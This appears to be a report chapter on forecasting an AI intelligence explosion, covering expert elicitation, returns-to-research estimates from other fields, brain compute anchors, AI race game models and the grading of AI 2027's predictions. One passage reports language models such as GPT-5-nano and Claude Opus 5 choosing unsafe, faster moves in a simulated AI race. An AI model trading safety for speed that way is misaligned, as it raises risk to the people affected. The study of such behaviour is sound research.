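METR's survey suggests a slower pace. The median respondent put the value of AI at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. The table shows how long uplift would take to rise from 2 to Kokotajlo's target of 20 at each pace.

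| Basis for the pace | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Months from 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic surveys, as reported | 2.0 months | 8 |
| Anthropic surveys, adjusted for Mythos Preview | 3.5 months | 15 |
| Kokotajlo's setting | 5 months | 21 |
| METR survey, change over the past year | 6.9 months | 29 |
| METR survey, change expected over the next year | 20.5 months | 87 |

The METR rows concern the value of all technical work, which should grow more slowly than coding speed, so the last row is not a forecast of the Automated Coder. People are also often poor at imagining exponential growth. Still, users of the technology expected its benefits to grow far more slowly than the model assumes, and there is no obvious reason to believe their reports about the present but ignore their expectations.

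The developers chose these inputs themselves, and two of the three had already published forecasts. They say that they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that they may still have favoured their existing views. Lifland, however, saw the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. With three parameters, seeing the output makes little difference, since anyone can estimate the date in their head.

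It is sometimes reasonable to revise a simulation's inputs because of the date it predicts. If reasonable-looking inputs imply something absurd, one of them is probably wrong. But a modeller who adjusts inputs until the date looks plausible can't count the model's output as further evidence for that date. An easy improvement would be to have someone else collect the values, record them before the first run, and publish every later change with its effect on the date.

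### Asking about the outcome

A modeller can also ask experts to forecast an outcome and compare their forecasts with the simulation's results. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, collected forecasts from AI specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. One question was whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median specialist gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. A modeller whose simulation put the chance at 60% would need a good explanation for the difference.

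Those answers already look a little low. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, though this covers only one company and falls short of a tripling. The estimate is also rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. But the pilot's question had more than three years left to run.

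The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of expert. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates seem inconsistent. The AI Futures Project points out that the answers also depended heavily on whether researchers gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability.

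A careful analyst would ask experts for each parameter in at least two ways. METR's survey did this for value, asking how long last month's work would have taken without AI and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need. The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2, so the uncertainty is at least that wide, even if every respondent was sincere.

### Forecasters' records

Forecasts about AI have started to resolve, so there is now some evidence about who makes accurate ones. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter.

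| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
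| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from Cybench, but the revenue forecasts were far off. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Most benchmark scores can't go above 100%, which limits how wrong a high forecast can be. Revenue has no comparable limit, and neither does the research output that feedback models are used to project.

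OpenAI also rates how much its models could help people create chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the company would raise this rating from medium to high, and it did. Many respondents had not expected AI to help non-experts much. Epoch AI cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI helps non-experts.

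These misses are a reason, though not a strong one, to suspect that the specialists' 20% and the superforecasters' 8% were both too low. When the largest errors about AI's abilities and revenue are underestimates, a forecaster who always predicts faster progress scores well. Scores from such a period can't distinguish insight from optimism, and doing so would take some years of disappointing progress.

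The misses share a direction, which also limits how much a larger panel can help. If the errors of 20 experts have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average is only about as accurate as that of two independent experts, and adding more people hardly improves it. A correlation that high is plausible, and it makes agreement between the experts weaker evidence than it appears. AI forecasters read the same METR charts and each other's posts, and some judgments enter the models more than once. For example, Greenblatt's views influenced both of Kokotajlo's uplift parameters, and Kwa took the exponent of 0.55 on labour from Greenblatt. Tadepalli's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration uses the same exponent.

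It is also unclear whether skill at forecasting trends carries over to forecasting thresholds. Half of the people in Epoch AI's review expected machines that beat humans at every task by 2030, and the other half expected them later. The first group made more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but the two were about equally accurate. If an analyst used the 2025 questions as Cooke's test questions, both groups would get nearly the same weight, and the weighting would not reduce their disagreement about when such machines will arrive.

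Questions about breaks in a trend would be more relevant, and a few have now resolved. Greenblatt follows AI research automation about as closely as anyone outside the companies, yet he had expected it to speed up progress much less in 2026 than METR found at Anthropic. One miss is weak evidence about his skill as a forecaster. But he was forecasting less than a year ahead, about a feedback effect that had already begun, and the models rely on experts to judge the same effect at a hundred or a thousand times today's amount of AI labour.

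## Other technologies as a source of parameter values

Experts can only guess how AI research will respond to a hundred times more labour, but some other technologies have decades of data on research effort and results. A modeller can estimate the returns to research, r, for computer chips or chess programs and use that value for AI. Davidson and Houlden took this approach, starting from an estimate for image recognition.

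### The transfer argument

Borrowing a value in this way relies on three premises:

1. Progress in the source field follows the same research law as progress in AI.
2. The measures of effort and progress in the source field match the quantities in the AI model.
3. The source field shares with AI research whatever determines the returns.

If all three are true, r for AI should be close to r for the source field. Any one can be false while the others are true. For example, a field could follow the law perfectly and still be a bad guide to AI because its easy discoveries ran out long ago.

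### Chips, crops and medicine

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published the best-known estimates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, and compared the growth of that number with the rate of progress. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

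For chips, the 18-fold increase in research effort points toward accelerating progress, though it looks like evidence against it. The increase is about 4.2 doublings of effort, and chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research got harder quickly because progress was so fast, with about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, which makes r about 5.

Other fields have a much lower r. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) list β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, for each field. They assume that λ is 1, so r is 1/β. That makes r about 0.3 for the whole US economy and between 0.14 and 0.27 for corn, soybeans and wheat. For cotton, r is 0.4 with one measure of research effort. With the other, research became more productive over time, so β is negative and r has no sensible value.

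Medicine has no r, because its progress is measured in years of life saved, which tend to rise by steady amounts, not steady percentages. The medical data also fit the research law badly. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards, whereas the law with a constant β allows only a decline. The rate of decline also depends on what counts as research. From 1975 to 2006, years of life saved per cancer publication fell by 0.6% a year, while years of life saved per clinical trial fell by 5.7% a year.

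The unit of progress matters just as much in fields that have an estimate of r. Measuring progress by the square of chip density would give an r of 10 instead of 5 from the same history. In a feedback model, a doubling of A has to mean that the same hardware can do twice as much research, and no one has shown that a doubling of chip density or corn yield is equivalent.

### Chess engines and other software

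Software seems a closer match. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the research law to five software fields. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted its gains in playing strength from 2013 to 2024 into compute savings, counting 100 rating points as about a twofold saving. They measured effort by the number of test runs a day on the project's shared testing platform.

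For each of the other four fields, the researchers had only one average rate of progress and a count of the people who had published papers on the subject. That isn't enough to estimate the law's parameters, so they began with a very wide prior distribution (a 90% range for r of 0.03 to 37.5) and updated it on the single rate.

| Field | What progress means | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
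| Chess engines | Less compute for the same playing strength | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition | Less training compute for the same accuracy | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Less training data for the same game score | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether logical conditions can all be true | Faster solutions | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, a method for optimising under constraints | Faster solutions | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

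The range for chess is a 95% interval that Tadepalli calculated from the reported standard error, and the others are 90% intervals. Four of the five intervals include 1.

Chess is also the only software field with enough data to test whether effort affected progress at all. Including effort makes the model fit significantly better, though Erdil and colleagues call the evidence weaker than they would like. They ran the same test on Bloom's data for the US economy, where the number of researchers and productivity rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that 66 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for telling λ from β. The test could not rule out a λ of zero, meaning that extra researchers had no effect. There may be good reasons to believe that research drives productivity, but that dataset provides little support for the premise that the law holds.

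The chess data can also be used to check the growth-ratio method, which the estimates from the AI labs' own record mostly depend on. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the ratio gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The ratio was also higher than the fitted value in the other four fields, though by only 1% for image recognition. This is a reason to suspect that the labs' ratios are too high, but the gap varies too much between fields to justify dividing them by three.

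### Where the comparison breaks down

Many software estimates depend partly on hardware growth. The clearest case is the rate for SAT solvers, which combines the usual two-year doubling time for chips with a study's finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. The highest r in the table therefore depends on a hardware trend, and "at least as much" makes it a lower bound on progress.

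Growth in experimental compute may also have inflated r in the AI fields, as it may have in the labs' own record. Forethought tried to correct for this. It started with figures like those in the table and raised them by up to a factor of two for improvements that stack with better training, such as fine-tuning, and by up to another factor of two for new capabilities. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which Forethought cut to 0.5 to 2 because compute would stop growing.

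The size of the cut is a judgment, and it largely determines the conclusion. If r is equally likely to fall in any doubling within the range, the chance that it exceeds 1 is 100% before the cut and 50% after it. Cutting r to a third, as Ho and Whitfill did, would make the chance 21%.

The effort measure for chess has a related problem. It counts test runs, which are experiments, so the r of 0.83 describes how progress responds to more experimental compute. For a software intelligence explosion, we need to know how progress responds to more labour when compute is fixed, and the chess data don't show that.

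Returns to research may also differ between small and large fields. Few people work on SAT solvers, so an additional researcher can probably find something no one has tried, while thousands of people already work on language models. Ideas from outside can also matter more in a small field. Stockfish made its biggest jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Machine learning researchers had done most of the research behind that step, which the count of chess tests doesn't include.

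Bloom and colleagues avoided some of these problems by choosing their cases carefully. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, they say they left out the falling price of light because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they didn't know how to count all the relevant research. AI probably has the same problem, since it draws on chip design, computer vision, linguistics and more. The fields with the cleanest estimates may therefore be the least like AI.

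Progress on a narrow task can also be much faster or slower than progress in general. According to OpenAI estimates collected by Forethought, the training compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months in image recognition, every four months in the board game Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota. If effort grew at the same rate in both, r for Dota would be about 19 times r for image recognition. The estimates for games are rougher and cover short periods. It is also unclear which of these rates would apply to an AI that does research, since it has to be good at many tasks.

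Estimates of r from algorithms outside AI are no more consistent. Forethought cites a survey in which the median class of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems. Compared with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, this suggests an r of about 4. But close to half of the classes barely improved, and the median is only just above them, so a slightly different selection of algorithms could have produced an r near zero.

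Every source field had human researchers, and their average ability may have fallen as their number grew, because the most able people tend to become researchers first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a study by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that this explains about half of the apparent duplication in research. Copies of an AI system are equally able. If λ is 0.5 for people and half of the shortfall from 1 is due to falling ability, λ for identical copies would be 0.75, and r would be 50% higher. But identical copies might have the same ideas, which would increase duplication. No one has measured which effect is larger.

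### The human brain as an anchor

Modellers have also used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. Nobody could observe this amount in 2020, but the brain shows that a physical system can learn to do a person's work. Ajeya Cotra's report that year for Open Philanthropy used the brain and its evolution as reference points for the estimate.

Cotra's lowest anchor was the computation a brain does over thirty years of growing up, about 10^24 operations. She assumed that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, and thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. The highest anchor, about 10^41, was her estimate of all the computation that nervous systems had done over the course of evolution. For most of the others, she estimated how much training a neural network would need if it used as much compute as a brain. She assigned a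 probability to each anchor, then projected algorithms, chip prices and spending to estimate when someone could afford the training run.

Davidson's 2023 model took its training requirement from this work, and GATE estimates its requirement in the same way. Both models therefore depend on the assumption that machine learning needs some knowable multiple of the compute that a brain or evolution used. The feedback equations can't be used to test that assumption, because the requirement is an input to them.

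The anchors cover 17 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so an error of one order of magnitude moves the date by about a year, and choosing the wrong anchor could move it by more than a decade. New AI systems also provide little evidence about which anchor is right. GPT-4's training run, completed in 2022, probably used more than 10^25 operations, over ten times the lowest anchor, yet GPT-4 couldn't do a researcher's job. That is evidence against the lowest anchor, but it barely helps in choosing between 10^30 and 10^36.

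This is a good reason for the AI Futures Project to have extrapolated from time horizons, and later from coding uplift and revenue. Every new model adds a data point to those trends. The modeller still has to decide what level is enough for an Automated Coder, but a wrong target would move the date far less than a wrong anchor. However, a trend line can't show whether a benchmark measures the abilities that research requires, which the brain definitely has.

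Newer models still use the brain, mainly to estimate how far AI software could improve. Forethought argues that the first AI systems able to do all AI research will probably need orders of magnitude more compute to train than a brain uses up to adulthood, so there should be a lot of room for more efficient training. This argument needs only a rough figure for the brain, which makes it safer than using the brain to set a date. But evolution shaped the brain before birth, so a count that starts at birth may leave out much of the compute that went into the brain. Room for improvement also doesn't determine how quickly researchers would find the improvements, which depends on r.

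### Using several imperfect analogues

No single field matches AI closely enough, so a modeller has to combine several. A sensible first step is to use a range at least as wide as the spread of estimates across those fields. Even the central estimates for the five software fields differ by a factor of four, and with their intervals included the range runs from 0.25 to 6.9. Reporting an average with a small error would treat the estimates as repeated measurements of one quantity, when they measure different fields.

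The next step is to state each adjustment separately, so that others can change it. The modeller can then leave out one field at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. The table gives the geometric mean of the five central estimates with each field left out in turn, then halves each result, as Forethought did for fixed compute.

| Fields included | Mean r | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.48 | 0.74 |
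| Without chess engines | 1.72 | 0.86 |
| Without linear programming | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Without image recognition | 1.49 | 0.75 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| Without SAT solvers | 1.19 | 0.60 |

Leaving out any one field does not move r across the threshold of 1, but halving r takes it below 1 in every row. Doubling r again to allow for new capabilities would put every row back above 1. The choice of analogues therefore matters less here than these adjustments, which have much less evidence behind them. A modeller with limited time would do better to measure how progress depends on compute than to look for a sixth field.

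Leaving out one field at a time doesn't reveal errors that all the fields share. All of them had human researchers and gained access to better hardware. Published estimates are also less independent than they seem. In Tadepalli's comparison, Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 and one of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, 1.26, are both based on image recognition, so their agreement is weak support for either.

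Measuring the parameters directly would help more than taking their values from other technologies. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress in AI would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, and knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

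## Simulating companies, investors and states

Even if every parameter in the feedback loop were measured, a modeller would still have to predict how people will act. Companies watch their rivals, copy what works, cut corners when they fall behind, and depend on investors who can lose confidence. Agent-based models can include such behaviour. In game models, which are closely related, the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no actor would want to change alone.

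### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small game model that later work on AI races still cites. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1−e, where e is the enmity between teams.

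If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also takes on an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1.

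Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the cases where teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

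More rivals and more enmity make disaster more likely here, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, so does information, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind.

But extra rivals can also lower the risk. When μ is 5, skill matters much more than corner-cutting. If enmity is also 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely wins against four others. So a policymaker using this model to decide whether mergers between labs are good would need to know μ, and it isn't clear how anyone would measure it.

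### Copying whoever does better

Companies may not work out an equilibrium, and evolutionary game theory instead models actors as tending to copy strategies with higher payoffs. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race this way, partly because data on the real one were hard to get. In its main setting, 100 developers race in pairs. Safe developers give up 1 unit of payoff each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers give up nothing and move at speed 1.5, but they risk losing everything, with probability p if they are always unsafe. Each round brings a benefit of 4, and the winner of the race gets 10,000. A developer can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, starting safe and then copying the rival's last move.

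When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers can each expect half of it. Two unsafe developers can too, but they finish s times as fast and keep the prize only with probability 1−p. If payoffs are counted per round, the unsafe pair earns s(1−p) times as much as the safe pair, and the thresholds that Han's group derived follow. Safety is better for the group when p is above 1−1/s, which is 0.33 at a speed of 1.5. But an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe one, so safety spreads by imitation only when p is above 1−1/(3s), which is 0.78 at the same speed. Between those values, unsafe development takes over even though everyone would be better off if everyone were safe.

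At risks below 0.33, the model implies that restraining unsafe developers makes society worse off. This conclusion depends heavily on counting payoffs per round. If the prize is worth the same whenever it arrives, the unsafe pair earns only 1−p times as much as the safe pair. Safety is then better for the group at any risk above zero, so there is no range of risks in which regulation does harm. Getting powerful AI sooner may well be worth something, but there is no particular reason to think its value rises in exact proportion to speed.

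The group's later work added penalties. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, a 2022 review, reports that punishing all unsafe developers leads to over-regulation when the risk is low. Punishing them only where there is a voluntary commitment to safety avoids this and still substantially reduces unsafe behaviour.

In some models, high risk eventually makes developers careful, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) it never does. The catastrophe there hits every rival no matter who causes it, so a company that expects its rival to deploy anyway gains nothing by waiting, and the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), whether firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range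 of human abilities) depends on how many firms there are. Above a critical number, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Game-theoretic models of states also depend on the payoffs they assume. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic games, much as earlier theorists treated nuclear weapons. Such games often assume that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes the opponent more likely to race. A model can be internally consistent under either assumption, so mathematics can't settle which payoffs are right.

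### People and language models in the same race

Researchers can at least observe how people play AI race games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed 338 paid online participants who raced in pairs for about nine rounds on average. Unsafe moves were faster and paid more, but a winner who had made them could lose everything. The maximum probability of that loss was 10%, 60% or 90%.

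The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found no significant difference, and a separate test of people's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, they found that when a participant was level with a rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the participant would play unsafe next. They also found in this analysis that people who were behind took more risks than people who were ahead.

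Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies. With strong imitation, unsafe play in the model falls from 98% to 1.9% between the two higher risk levels, which is very different from the experimental results. The model fits best when imitation is so weak that a player has only a 52% chance of copying a strategy that earns 10 points more. A population choosing among the four strategies at random would be unsafe half the time, and the participants were unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that people copy more successful strategies. The finding about rivals' moves is more useful, but Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting it as causal, and online participants playing for small sums may behave differently from AI executives.

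Role-playing exercises give participants more time to think about the situation. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising over four years. It reports that races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial. The players made real choices, but only among options the designers had set.

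Language models cost less than human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same two-player race. The rate of unsafe moves in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. A clustering algorithm found eleven typical patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

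GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but more than half of its games fitted none of the eleven patterns. A modeller who calibrated to the average would pick it and get the wrong behaviour. The models also may not understand the game. Pham's group tested a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models probably do better, but they still disagree so much that the choice of model largely determines the result.

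Some enthusiasts overstate how well agent-based simulations have been validated. Jonas, Echo and colleagues, who are developing such a simulator for AI policy, describe the approach as "empirically validated", largely because a programming error once caused a lifelike epidemic in the online game World of Warcraft. Real people spread that epidemic, so it is not evidence that simulated agents behave realistically, let alone like AI companies.

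### Progress that spreads between companies

The race models leave out the feedback from AI to AI research. Burtsev includes this feedback and extends his reproduction number from one company to several, but doesn't model the companies' choices. One number measures how much of an improvement a company regenerates through its own research, and another measures how much it gains from each rival's improvement through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs.

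Suppose that companies A and B each regenerate 0.8 of any improvement in the next development cycle, and that each also gains 0.3 of the other's. Both are below 1, so either would see its gains fade if it were alone. Now A makes an improvement of size 1:

| Cycle | A, if alone | A, with sharing | B, with sharing | Total with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
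| 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.59 |

The total grows by 10% every cycle because the pair's reproduction number is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If each company gained only 0.15 from the other, the number would be 0.95 and the improvement would fade. Small spillovers also add up across many companies. With ten companies that each gain 0.03 from every rival, the number is 0.8 + 9 × 0.03 = 1.07. So even if a company proved from its own accounts that it was below the threshold of 1, the industry could still be above it.

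Burtsev simulated three versions of the industry. The time from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it was 6.1 years with closed laboratories, 2.8 years with open exchange and 4.4 years with competition between global blocs. These differences can't be attributed to openness alone, because the versions also differ in research effort and development cycle length. Burtsev calls all these settings illustrative. The simulated actors also don't respond to each other. A company that saw rivals profiting from its papers might stop publishing, which would lower the spillovers that the result depends on.

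### Investors' expectations

Companies need funding to race. In *GATE*, a single planner provides it and, in the baseline version, knows the future perfectly. *GATE* uses this setup to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures" and leaves other arrangements for later work. The setup may partly explain why its investment figure for 2025 was so far above actual spending.

Investors have to guess future revenue, and their guesses can move funding in ways that a planner with foresight would not. Suppose investors expect revenue to grow next year by the same factor as last year, and provide funds equal to the revenue they expect. When a company's revenue rises from $10 billion to $40 billion, they provide $160 billion. Revenue then only doubles, to $80 billion, so they expect $160 billion again and funding stops growing. The supply of chips for research may stop growing too.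 A planner who foresaw revenue of $80 billion and then $160 billion would have provided those amounts.

It is hard to find out what investors expect. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated what revenue would justify the prices they paid. OpenAI announced a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, when its revenue was about $2 billion a month. If investors require a 15% annual return and the company eventually keeps 25% of revenue as free cash, it needs revenue of $1.32 trillion in the tenth year, and about three-quarters of its value comes from cash generated after that year. If they require 10% and it keeps 40%, it needs $347 billion. The same valuation is therefore consistent with expected revenues that differ almost fourfold.

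Peterson accepts that the calculation can't establish what investors believed. Some of them also sell computing services to the companies they fund, so they might invest even if they expected a modest return on the shares. A modeller who writes a rule for investors has to decide which of these motives matters, and can't tell from the share price.

### Which behaviour past data can check

Some behavioural rules are easy to test. The simplest budget rule, that a company spends what it earns, already fails for the leading labs. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in one year, roughly 150% of its revenue. Peterson reports that Anthropic lost over $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, so its costs were at least 2.7 times its revenue. A better rule would include outside funding, and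 a modeller could fit it to a few years of data and test it on the following year. But the data are thin because, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes, OpenAI and Anthropic are private and don't publish their accounts.

Reactions to rivals are also testable. The experiment with paid participants suggests that companies will take more risks after a rival does. Researchers could use the dates of major releases to check whether rivals shorten their safety testing, cut prices or bring launches forward in the following weeks. The main difficulty is that companies often release models at about the same time because they got the same new chips, which can look like a reaction. Comparing releases that rivals expected with ones that surprised them would help tell the two apart.

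No past data can show how a company or government would act if it were about to gain a decisive lead in AI, because none has been in that position. The stakes would be much larger than in any product launch, and the people deciding might be different, since a government could take control. Armstrong's enmity parameter matters most at that point, and a value inferred from ordinary commercial rivalry might be far too low or too high. Asking executives what they would do might help somewhat, but they have obvious reasons to say they would be careful.

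A race model can therefore support the claim that a mechanism is coherent and arises under certain conditions, but not that OpenAI or China will behave that way. For example, if teams can trade safety for speed and care who wins, publishing their capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Results that hold under different behavioural rules deserve more weight. More competitors usually mean more danger in both Armstrong's model and Bueno de Mesquita's, whereas the harm from regulation in Han's model depends on how the model counts the prize.

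## Testing models against events as they happen

Past data can't settle which equations or behavioural rules are right, partly because modellers have already seen it and can fit their models to it. A prospective test prevents this fitting by comparing a model's recorded prediction with what happens afterwards. Passing counts for more if the test is severe, meaning that a wrong model would probably fail it.

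In a severe test, the modeller states in advance what will count as a correct prediction, rival models predict something different, and the modeller can't change the prediction, the measure or the list of graded items after results come in. An outcome that all the models expect can't favour any of them. A 2025 forecast that AI companies would buy more chips in 2026 would have tested almost nothing, even if it were precise and unalterable, because everybody expected it.

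### The grading of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible" and named predictive accuracy as their goal. They gave figures for benchmark scores, compute, revenue and AI's speed-up of research.

The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, gave each quantity a pace of progress, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. Some of the comparisons were:

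| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Giving the 15 predictions equal weight gave a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging within categories first, and then across them, gave 58% to 66%, and Lifland and Kokotajlo settled on roughly 65%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which they consider less central than capabilities. Their reason is sensible, but they gave it in the same post as the results, and a strict test would have fixed the weights in April 2025.

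A similar problem arose with the time horizon, because the graph the group originally shared contained an error. METR's measurements rose at 0.66 times the pace of that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model. The second figure is more informative about the model's equations, but the first compares reality with the published prediction.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its verdict to between 70% and 90%, depending on which metrics it used and how it combined them. It said its biggest error was in predicting public salience, or how much the public thinks about AI. The survey it had chosen showed no change, but the group thought AI had become much more salient and wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure. The scenario also had the Chinese Communist Party consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and heavily prioritising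 compute, but the group saw no sign of either. The ECI puts Chinese models about seven months behind, close to the group's estimate of about six.

The group changed which predictions it graded as well as its verdict. It removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions because they were old, and it left out the largest Chinese company's compute budget for lack of data. These removals don't clearly make the scenario look more accurate. The SWE-bench Verified score had risen only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, so dropping that prediction probably raised the average, but compute had been mostly on pace.

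A revised estimate of how much AI speeds up software research mattered more. The AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because it wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which AI slowed developers down. By its revised figures, the speed-up in late 2025 was only about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that by the group's own estimate this speed-up was at 17% of the prediction, and that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's developers replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

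Other graders could avoid some of these disputes by committing to their criteria. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

### From the trend to the takeoff

The AI Futures Project used the grade to forecast. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also slowed the scenario's takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, to the 65% pace, so that it ran from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after they allowed for slower growth in compute and staff. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the 65% pace among the reasons for moving Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

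Most of the graded quantities rose while people still did nearly all the research, so they test the early trend but not the feedback loop that is supposed to produce the takeoff. If compute and benchmark scores grow more slowly than the scenario predicted, the takeoff should start later. Predicting that it will also take longer requires an extra assumption about the returns to research, which could still be higher or lower than the scenario assumed.

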